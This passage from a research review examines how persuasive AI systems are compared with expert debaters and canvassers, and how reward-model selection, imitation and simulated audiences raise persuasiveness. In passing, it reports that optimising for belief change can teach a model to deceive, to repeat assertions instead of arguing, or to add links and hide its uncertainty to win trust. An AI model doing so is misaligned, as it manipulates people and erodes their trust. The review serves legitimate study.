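The fourth experiment had charity canvassers ask for donations, a more familiar task for them than persuading strangers about policy. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant chatted with a canvasser or an AI, or had a neutral conversation, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

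People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The difference between the canvasser and the AI was 14.7p (interval 11.3p to 18.1p). The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, but more of the difference came from donors giving larger amounts.

The AI in this experiment was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. The researchers instructed it to explain what a donation would achieve in practice, which had worked well in earlier research on political action. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on every technique the researchers asked about, from stirring emotions to helping people plan what they would do. This may just be because people who felt convinced rated the AI highly on everything.

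Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that Hackenburg and colleagues overstate this result, because fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The objection is fair, since the money was a bonus that participants had only just received, and giving away 50p of it is very different from setting up a monthly payment. The canvassers were also typing to people they couldn't see. The result does show that AI's advantage extends beyond answers on an attitude scale, but not that an AI would raise three times as much as a canvasser on the doorstep.

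### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

After the first experiment, 43 of the elite debaters came back to learn from the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, they could chat with it, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the listener. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have said in their place.

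The debaters changed how they argued. They wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped at all. AI's lead over them was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. (The 6.0 compares debaters with AI in the same experiment, while the 4.6 in the table uses AI's average over three experiments.)

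The researchers then tested the AI with slower, shorter replies. In the first experiment, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write each message, which averaged about 54 words. The AI had started replying in less than a second and written 294 words. For the new test, the researchers delayed the AI's replies by about 92 seconds on average and aimed for an average length of 51 words.

Getting the length right took some work, because the models often missed the number of words they had been asked for. The researchers corrected for this each day with a simple formula:

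Next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations finished. If the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 57 by the halfway point, its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. In the end, the AI averaged 55 words per message.

When the AI had to write at human length and typing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits lowered the AI's score by 4.2 points compared with the unrestricted version in the same experiment, which used the same models with the same knowledge. This is the best evidence on why AI beats expert humans, because the researchers randomly assigned listeners to the restricted or unrestricted AI.

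The test doesn't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the researchers changed both together. Listeners may also have lost interest while waiting a minute and a half for a short reply. AI may still have other advantages over ordinary people. Even when restricted to slow, short messages, it matched the coached debaters, who moved listeners by 9.7 points, about twice as far as the ordinary workers did. The restricted AI would probably have beaten those workers, though the researchers didn't test this directly.

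The software may have made human typing speed a bigger handicap than necessary. Nobody could copy and paste, and persuaders couldn't start typing until the listener had replied. The researchers reasonably wanted to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. But a real campaign worker could paste in a prepared answer with figures and sources, which might close some of the gap.

### Does AI win by making more claims?

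Hackenburg and colleagues think length and speed matter because they let an AI fit more facts into the conversation. They used software to count claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and the restricted AI made about 12.

Listeners' ratings fit this explanation, since the restrictions mainly affected how informative the AI seemed. When the researchers restricted the AI, listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by only about half as much, and they found the AI more human-like.

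The researchers also compared 13 groups from the first two experiments, some human and the rest different versions of the AI. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects. On such a scale, going from 10 to 20 claims counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The pattern also held among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone, although there were only four human groups.

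In individual conversations too, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans once they accounted for the number of claims. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is evidence against the idea that long messages work simply because they are long.

However, a correlation across 13 groups can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the groups differed in many other ways. A newer AI model may make more claims and also choose better ones, explain them more clearly or respond more closely to the listener. Talented human persuaders may differ from ordinary workers in the same ways. Any of these differences could make a group more persuasive and be mistaken for an effect of the claims. The experiment with the restricted AI avoids some of this problem because it compared the same models,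 but length and speed fell along with the number of claims.

This account also doesn't easily explain the coached debaters' results. Their 54% increase in claims amounted to only about 1.6 more per conversation, from roughly three to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12, more than twice as many, and did no better. If the AI lost 4.2 points by dropping from 37 claims to 12, the debaters should have done worse still with even fewer. Perhaps they chose better claims, or made up the difference with skills that a count of claims doesn't measure. To isolate the effect of the number of claims, researchers would need to keep length and speed the same and randomly vary only how many claims the AI makes.

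Even if making more claims persuades people, it isn't clear why. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, in which case an AI could get some of the benefit of personalisation without knowing anything about the person. Or listeners might not weigh the claims much and just assume that a position with so many arguments behind it must be sound. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

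How worried we should be about this result depends on its explanation. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), considers it good news for human reasonableness because it suggests that people respond to evidence. That is a natural reading if listeners weigh each claim or find the one that answers their own doubt, but the result is much less reassuring if they are only impressed by the number of claims.

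### Speaking aloud, with an opponent

AI would probably lose some of its advantage in a spoken debate. It can write 300 words almost instantly, but it can't say them much faster than a human without losing the audience. Formal debates also usually give both sides the same amount of time. This may be one reason why Llama only matched the debaters it faced, though it was also older than most of the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

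Humans may also benefit from being seen and heard. A persuader's warmth or reputation could matter more in a courtroom than in a chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues are cautious about this because earlier research found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than the same messages in text. Another experiment found that high-quality, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

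An opponent could make a bigger difference. Someone who hears 37 claims from an AI has to spot the weak ones alone, usually on a subject they know less about than the AI does. In a debate, a skilled human could ignore most of those claims and attack the two or three that the case depends on. Natarajan, similarly, did not need to dispute that preschool is good for children.

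## How can a system learn what an audience responds to, and how much does prior data help?

The AI that beat expert debaters had instructions from researchers to rely on information, a lesson people had drawn from past audiences. A system can also learn from audiences directly, by imitating conversations that worked or by using a reward model to predict which of several replies will work best. A developer with no records of real audiences can have the system practise on a simulated one.

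### Learning from 56,283 conversations

The largest test of imitation and reward models is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. Their three experiments involved 42,357 different adults in the United Kingdom, though they report 76,977 participants because some people took part more than once. Participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group, as in the experiments with expert persuaders. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid.

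The first experiment supplied the training data for the other two. To find conversations worth imitating, the researchers dropped those with the weakest models. They then estimated each remaining participant's final attitude from the issue, the person's starting attitude and facts such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people's attitudes had moved furthest beyond that estimate, and trained two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 on about 9,300 of them. The smaller version has 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the larger has 405 billion.

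The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using both successful and unsuccessful conversations. They cut off each of the 56,283 conversations at every turn and trained the model to predict, from the text so far, how much the listener's opinion would change by the end. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote several possible replies to each message (12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This is called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of candidates.

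| Persuading model | No extra training | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

The table shows persuasive effects from the second experiment, in points. On average across the two models, the reward model added 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75) and imitation added 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69), so imitation may not have helped.

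With the reward model's help, the small Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved people by about 8.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That may be true, but the reward model that chose among the small Llama's replies was itself a version of GPT-4o. The researchers didn't test whether a small reward model could choose as well.

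Selection helped the most advanced commercial models much less. It made no detectable difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third. The average over both was 0.63 points, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.05.

### How much can selection gain?

A simple formula helps explain these results:

Expected gain ≈ r × s × m(k)

The correlation between the reward model's scores and the true effects of the replies is r, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The spread, s, is the standard deviation of those true effects, in points. The term m(k) is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.63 for 12 draws and 1.87 for 20.

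The best-scoring of 12 replies typically scores 1.63 standard deviations above average. If the scores were perfect, its true effect would be equally far above average. But a reply can also score high because the reward model overrated it, so only a fraction r of the advantage is real.

Suppose r is 0.5 and the candidates differ by about 2 points. Then choosing from 12 candidates gains 0.5 × 2 × 1.63 ≈ 1.6 points, and choosing from 20 gains about 1.9. Improving the prediction helps more. If better data raised r to 0.6, choosing from 12 candidates would gain 2.0 points, slightly more than choosing from 20 does when r is 0.5. A perfect predictor would gain 3.3 points from 12 candidates. With r at 0.5, matching that would take more than a thousand candidates, because each new candidate is less likely to beat the best one so far.

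Selection also needs candidates that differ in persuasiveness. If the spread is only half a point, choosing among the same 12 candidates gains about 0.4 points, however different their wording looks. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models benefited less because their developers' post-training may make their replies more uniform. The formula supports part of that explanation. For the open models, dividing the gain by m(12) gives an r × s of about 1.4 (2.32 ÷ 1.63). For the commercial models in the third experiment, which had more candidates, the same calculation gives about 0.4 (0.80 ÷ 1.87). The commercial models therefore gained less despite having more candidates, but we can't tell whether their replies were more alike or the reward model was worse at ranking them.

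These calculations treat a whole conversation as one choice, but in the experiments the system chose a reply at every turn, so each choice may have contributed only a few tenths of a point. All the candidates also followed the same persuasion strategy. A system that could also choose between strategies would have more varied candidates, so the researchers think they underestimated what selection can do.

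The same reasoning may explain why imitation did so little. The standard errors in the paper imply that people's final attitudes typically differed by about 15 points from what their starting attitudes would predict. Most of that difference comes from the listener, not the conversation. If conversations typically differ in persuasiveness by about 2 points, the correlation between one listener's movement and the quality of the conversation is only about 2 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.13. The top quarter of a bell curve averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so a model that perfectly imitated the top quarter of conversations would gain about 0.13 × 2 × 1.27 ≈ 0.3 points. That is close to the 0.26 points the researchers measured, but the 2-point spread is my assumption and the weak point of this estimate.

 

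The reward model learned from the same noisy outcomes, but it could average over tens of thousands of them to find which features of a reply tended to go with a change of mind. One of these was information, and the replies it chose for the Llama models added about 1.15 checkable claims per conversation. In the same study, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the added claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. Unless those claims were unusually good, the reward model must also have learned something besides the number of claims.

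### Better selection or a bigger model?

Larger models were also more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). The smallest model in the study, with half a billion parameters, moved people by only 1.2 points.

Selection with a reward model achieved a similar gain with less computing. The smaller Llama with a reward model was more persuasive than the larger one without it, even though the larger one took about 50 times as much computing to train.

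Among commercial models, size was not reliably related to persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. By the study's trend, a hundredfold increase in computing would add only 3.2 points. The difference between the two versions shows that ordinary product updates can change a model's persuasiveness by more than a reward model did. It doesn't show that anyone was trying to make the model persuasive, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained either version.

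### A study in which imitation worked

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the opposite pattern. They had 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny. They first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. The second stage raised the average attitude change from 0.10 to 0.18 on their scale, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations.

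The next step, preference optimisation, trained the model on pairs of arguments for the same claim, making it more likely to write like the one that had moved readers more. This raised the average only from 0.178 to 0.185.

Much of the disagreement about imitation may come from differences in the starting models. A model just trained on conspiracy websites can improve a lot by imitating any collection of competent arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold a sensible conversation, so those models had less to gain from imitation.

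Preference optimisation also differs from best-of-k selection in that it changes the model in advance, whereas best-of-k selection uses a reward model to compare candidate replies during the conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues built their preference pairs from the same small dataset they had used for imitation, so, as they suggest, this last stage added little new information about audiences.

The study was also too small to rule out a useful gain, with about 170 readers for each version of the model. The published averages imply a 95% interval for preference optimisation of roughly −0.05 to 0.06, the top of which is not far below the 0.08 gained from imitation. The researchers did not preregister the study. Their GPT-4 texts also did no better than neutral ones, even though GPT-4 has moved readers by several points in other experiments, so the texts or the measure may have been unusual.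 The *Science* study is stronger evidence on conversations, but it doesn't show that imitation is useless for a model that starts out arguing badly.

### Practising on simulated listeners

Collecting conversations with real people is slow and expensive. A simulated audience, such as a voter choosing between candidates or a court deciding on guilt, can answer thousands of messages a day, and a system can use its reactions as the training signal.

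Practice on a simulated listener can appear to produce very large gains. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters trained this way won the listener's full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models that had only instructions, did so in 25.8%. The training rewarded both the listener's final agreement and changes in belief along the way. The success rate was 35.8% when only final agreement was rewarded and 19.2% when only changes in belief were. The simulated listener could become more receptive without committing to anything, much as people in the petition experiments could change their attitude without signing.

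A persuader that practises on only one kind of listener may do badly with others. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, therefore varied how their simulated listeners reacted to evidence. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with one model as the prosecution and another as the court. Some courts updated their beliefs as probability theory requires, while cautious ones followed a rule like this:

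New belief = c × old belief + (1 − c) × belief the evidence warrants

If c is 0.5, a court that starts 30% sure of guilt and hears evidence that warrants 70% certainty ends up 50% sure. Small models trained on a mixture of courts changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12% more than those trained only on the textbook kind. But the listeners in the final test were also language models, so this doesn't show that the training would help with a human jury.

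Simulated listeners can also respond to the wrong things. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested them with a persuader that only repeated that a statement was true or false. Ordinary simulated listeners changed their beliefs more in response to this than to arguments from GPT-5. On internet censorship, one listener's belief rose from about 3 to 92 out of 100 after repetition, but barely changed after real arguments.

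The researchers then ranked five leading language models and a persuader that only repeated itself. The repetitive persuader came first with one kind of simulated listener and second with another, but last with a listener they had designed to track connected beliefs and update them step by step. A system trained on the first two kinds of listener could therefore learn to repeat itself instead of arguing. It could also learn to deceive, because training only on belief change does not separate honest tactics from dishonest ones, as *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports.

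The improved listener is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. It scored 81 out of 100 for seeming human, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for ordinary simulated listeners, but a language model gave those scores. Moore and colleagues found that all three simulators reproduced real people's belief changes about equally well.

### Can simulated audiences predict real ones?

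If a campaign uses a simulated audience only to choose which messages to test on people, the simulation just has to rank the messages roughly correctly. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review, describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of many experimental effects, often better than human experts. It also notes blind spots, especially on subjects involving gender, ethnicity or social norms.

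In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three foreign policy experiments with simulated participants. The simulations got the direction of the effects right but could get their size wrong. The researchers recommend using simulations to decide which ideas are worth testing on people.

Simulated listeners also reproduce the finding that conversation persuades more than a single message. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), one message moved a simulated listener by an average of at most 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, while the most persuasive model moved it by 1.27 points over three rounds.

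The results for vaccination are much worse. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), language models simulated people in real trials of ways to encourage vaccination. Some models' estimates of the vaccination rate were off by as much as 75 percentage points, and the effects they predicted varied erratically in size and direction. Models trained on pilot data from the trials could predict individual decisions only in Sweden, where the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccination. There they made the trial's estimates up to 15% more precise, but a standard statistical model using the same answers did about as well, so the improvement seems to have come from the questions about attitudes rather than the language model.

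More data from real experiments can make simulations of human responses more accurate. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. In studies the models had not seen, the best model's answers matched the distribution of human answers 26% more closely than before training.

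*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns in its title that a simulation can match people's answers without predicting what will change them. In a hypothetical example, real support for a policy averages 50 without a message and 54 with it, while a simulation gives 52 both times. The simulation is only 2 points off in each case, but it misses the message's entire 4-point effect.

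### Who has the data?

Professional judgement is a poor substitute for testing. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which people who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups predicted how well 172 messages on 21 issues would work. They did no better than members of the public, and neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*. Their r in the selection formula was therefore close to zero.

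Campaigns get real responses by testing ads on survey panels. Hewitt and colleagues analysed an archive of these tests from 51 campaigns, all of which had used the testing company Swayable. They had access to every experiment in the archive, so campaigns couldn't hide their failures. Swayable says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests in 2025 for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts. The company has reason to promote the tests it sells, but its statement suggests that it holds responses collected for many competing campaigns.

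The formula gives a rough estimate of how much testing helps. The archive has about four ads per experiment, and m(4) is 1.03. If the spread between ads was about half of the 2.3-percentage-point average effect for 2018 races below the presidential level, a perfect test of four ads would find one whose effect is 1.2 percentage points above average. A real test, with a limited number of people per ad, would achieve only part of this gain. The gain applies to every voter who sees the ad, so it is worth most to campaigns that can afford to show it widely. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing can increase the influence of money in elections.

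Social media platforms have far more data, but it measures popularity rather than persuasion. Dalmiere and colleagues describe earlier research that drew 1.57 million pairs of similar messages from 180 million promotional tweets. The same author had posted both messages in a pair at around the same time, but one got many more likes. Comparing these messages removes much of the effect of the author's fame and the subject. But people often like a message because they already agree with it, so a model trained on likes may learn to please supporters instead of persuading opponents.

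AI developers can see huge numbers of conversations and can change the model, but they usually lack a measure of what people believed before and after a chat. Hackenburg and colleagues had to pay participants to get one. Developers could ask users similar questions about their beliefs or try to infer their attitudes from what they write, though the inferences would be noisier.

Debate archives are less useful for learning what persuades judges than their size suggests. The three million cards that DeepDebater searches show what debaters chose to quote, but not which quotations persuaded a judge. Smaller public collections do record outcomes. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) describes a model that learned from such collections to predict which of two messages was more persuasive, based on scores for six persuasion strategies. Even a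 dataset with real outcomes may be useful for one goal and not for another. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026), models trained on conversations about charity predicted donations and changes of mind better than chance, but not whether people would agree.

### New topics and new audiences

In the second and third experiments of the *Science* study, most of the issues had also appeared in the reward model's training data, and the participants came from the same British survey platform. This made the test easier. The model may have learned general lessons, such as when to answer an objection, or it may have learned which arguments work for particular issues. Only the general lessons would help with a new issue.

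The selection formula implies that if r falls from 0.5 on familiar issues to 0.2 on new ones, the gain from 12 candidates drops from 1.6 points to about 0.7. Researchers could measure the drop by training a reward model on some issues and testing it on others, ideally in another country.

Kolluri and colleagues found that training on past experiments improved predictions for new ones, but the vaccination trials show that a model can fail badly on an unfamiliar question. What persuades voters also changes between elections, so old data may be less useful than the ability to keep running new tests, which again favours campaigns with money.

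## Which wording, sources and presentation change minds?

A reward model's scores show which of twelve replies is likely to persuade best, but not why. Researchers can test what makes a message persuasive by varying one feature at random and measuring attitudes afterwards. They have done this for an AI's general approach to arguing, for conversation compared with a written message, and for labels that say an AI wrote the message. The evidence on citations and length is weaker because most of it measures which answers people trust or prefer, not whether they change their minds.

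### Eight ways to argue

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly chose one of eight instructions for the AI in each conversation.

| Strategy | What the instruction told the AI to do |
|---|---|
| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible |
| Information | Present lots of good facts and evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
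| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's own moral values |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mixed | Read descriptions of the other strategies and use any or none of them |

Telling the AI to provide information changed attitudes most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 points for the plain instruction to be persuasive. The second-best instruction beat the plain one by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction.

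These results fit the view that new information tends to move people in the same direction, whatever their politics. They count against the rival theory that people reason mainly to protect their political identity. If that theory were right, people should dismiss facts that conflict with their identity, and appeals to their values or their group should work better.

However, the experiment tested how well an AI carries out each approach, which may differ from how well a human would. An AI has no personal experiences to share, so it has to invent or borrow stories. Deep canvassing also takes time, and some participants may have left before the AI made much of an argument.

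Human persuaders don't seem to have gained from relying on stories, the listener's values or open questions either. In the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the humans what they had relied on. In 71% of conversations, they said they had relied on these approaches more than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, though, because the persuaders chose their own approach.

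The same problem affects *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), an analysis of 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to Save the Children. The type of strategy predicted donations poorly, and guilt-tripping was associated with less giving. Guilt may have put people off, or persuaders may have tried it only after the other person had started refusing.

The lead for information also applies only to attitudes, since it came last for signatures in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

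### How much is an extra claim worth?

Instructions that led the AI to make more checkable claims also tended to change attitudes more. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the number of claims and the final attitudes for each of the eight instructions, then fitted a line through the results. On that line, attitudes rose by 0.30 points for each extra claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, the AI would need seven or eight extra claims to produce the information instruction's lead of about 2.3 points over the plain instruction.

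The slope is still only an association, even though the researchers assigned the instructions at random. The information instruction caused both more claims and more persuasion, but it may also have improved the AI's arguments in other ways. (It made some models less accurate too.)

Each extra claim probably adds less than the one before. When the researchers later slowed the AI to human speed and shortened its messages, it made about 25 fewer claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the expected drop was 7.5 points, but the actual drop was only 4.2. The later experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough.

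In the *Science* study, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all combinations of model, training and instruction, and for 75% among commercial models.

### Does it help to sound certain?

Tone might explain some of the rest. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied it in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a quiz of ten two-option questions that paid people for correct answers. Of the 888 quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 180 worked alone. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader the right or the wrong answer to argue for. The human persuaders earned more when quiz takers chose the assigned answer.

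People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The table shows how often the others did.

| Persuader | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude therefore helped people more than the humans did when it argued for the right answer, and harmed them more when it argued for a wrong one. Overall, people chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer the humans argued for 59.9% of the time, a gap of 7.6 percentage points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). Wrong answers cost people money, so this is evidence that their decisions changed.

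A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, which did better than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison is less reliable because the humans came from the first experiment.

To explain Claude's lead, Liu and colleagues looked at how it wrote. Claude used about 70 words per question, while the humans used 14. It also used more "maximizers", words of complete conviction such as "absolutely" and "definitely". The researchers estimated how much of the lead came through each feature with a simple product:

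Part of the lead ≈ (how much more Claude used the feature) × (how much more often people complied when a persuader used it)

For maximizers, the difference in use was 0.15 on the researchers' scale, and each additional unit was associated with 10.4 percentage points more compliance. Multiplying the two gives about 1.6 percentage points, which is close to the 1.5 the researchers reported and about a fifth of Claude's lead.

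Maximizers were the only feature with a clear effect when the researchers considered five features together, but they aren't necessarily the most important one. The estimate for length was larger, at 4.8 percentage points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so length could explain most of Claude's lead or none of it. The analysis was also exploratory, and the researchers didn't randomly vary how confident the persuaders sounded. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

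Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their experiments with expert persuaders and didn't find it. Their AI used fewer maximizers than the humans, and adjusting for words of conviction and doubt did not reduce its lead over them.

The results may disagree because one study used a quiz and the other used political arguments. A quiz taker who is unsure of a fact can reasonably treat confidence as a sign that the other person knows it, but few people would support proportional representation because an argument for it used the word "absolutely". The two studies also used different models, and newer models may write less emphatically.

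Claude started the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the humans, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, while the humans stayed as persuasive as before. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. A chatbot that someone uses every day would have many more chances to be caught giving a wrong answer than one they use in a single experiment.

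### Do citations change minds or only win trust?

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults, who saw answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some saw the answers with links to references and others without. The links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid or invented links did so just as much as real ones.

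Links significantly raised trust on inflation, civilian oversight of the police and whether AI will replace jobs. They had no significant effect on the other six subjects, which included gun control, immigration and taxes. This may be because people already have firm views on those subjects, but splitting the results by subject also makes real effects harder to detect.

Li and Aral also highlighted parts of the answers to show how confident the AI was. The highlighting lowered trust, even when some of it marked high confidence. A system that learns from trust ratings could therefore learn to add links and hide its uncertainty.

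A smaller experiment had mostly similar results. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot anything they liked and rate how much they trusted the answers. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some people, the software replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, though random ones raised it less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

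People checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, though they just had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have revealed bad sources, or people may have checked because they were already suspicious.

The largest collection of evidence comes from public votes. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a website where people asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous AI systems and voted for the better one. They collected 12,652 votes and used them to estimate what makes an answer win:

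Chance that answer A beats answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Here e is about 2.718 and d is A's total advantage over B, which the researchers calculated by giving each feature a weight. If d is 0, each answer has a 50% chance. The weight for the number of citations was 0.209, so an answer that is one unit ahead on citations and otherwise equal would win about 55% of the time. (A unit is a standardised difference between the two answers, not one citation.)

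The researchers then had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. People rewarded irrelevant citations (weight 0.273) almost as much as ones that supported the claim (0.285).

They also slightly preferred answers that cited technology sites, community platforms such as Substack, or social media, and slightly disfavored answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles may be too broad for some questions or out of date for others. These are correlations, though, and answers with more citations may also have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure.

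None of these three studies measured whether anyone changed their opinion, and trust may not be a good guide to that. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but thought its advice was just as good and were just as willing to use it. People may likewise come to trust a source more without accepting what it tells them.

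Little evidence connects the choice of sources to changes in belief. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) is one of the few examples. People moved further towards the truth when an AI showed them sources with different political leanings than when all the sources leaned the same way. But the AI mixed its sources in only 241 cases, against 962 where it didn't, and the mix seems to have depended on what it found rather than on random assignment. People may simply have been easier to persuade on questions that had sources on both sides.

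This research doesn't show whether a campaign should quote official statistics or a politician from her own party to the retired nurse considering proportional representation. It suggests that she would trust an answer more if it included a link, though she probably wouldn't open it.

### Conversation, length and voice

The case for conversation rests on measured changes in attitude. The 200-word messages that Hackenburg and colleagues compared with chats in the *Science* study moved people by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote them and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. The researchers report that conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. (Their published figures for GPT-4o, a gain of 2.94 points over a message effect of 6.1, actually give 48%.)

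Some of this gain may come from the amount of material rather than the exchange itself. Most people can read 200 words in about a minute, whereas a nine-minute conversation lets the AI make many more claims. A longer article might close part of the gap if people were willing to read it, but it couldn't answer objections its author didn't expect.

Other research is divided. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their result contrasts sharply with that of a smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that interactive formats were more persuasive than single messages after controlling for other differences between the experiments it combined. The *Science* study is the best evidence of the three because it is large and directly compares the two formats using the same model.

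The effect of length on persuasion is harder to judge, because people like longer answers whether or not they find them convincing. In the *Search Arena* votes, length had a weight of 0.334, a larger weight than the number of citations had. An answer one unit ahead on length would win about 58% of the time. The weight was less than half as large when people wanted to look up a single fact, presumably because extra text makes the fact harder to find.

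A system tuned to win such votes would learn to write longer answers. This might incidentally make it more persuasive, since longer answers have room for more claims, but it could also learn to pad. Votes alone can't distinguish extra claims from padding. These studies did not test how headings, bullet points or bold type affect attitudes.

There is even less evidence on voice. Almost all of these experiments used typed text, and the earlier finding that video adds little to a political message came from tests of recorded messages, not spoken conversations.

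### Does a label saying "AI" weaken the message?

Some governments want labels on AI-generated content, and the European Union's AI Act includes such a requirement. If people discount text they know a machine wrote, labels would also protect them from AI persuasion.

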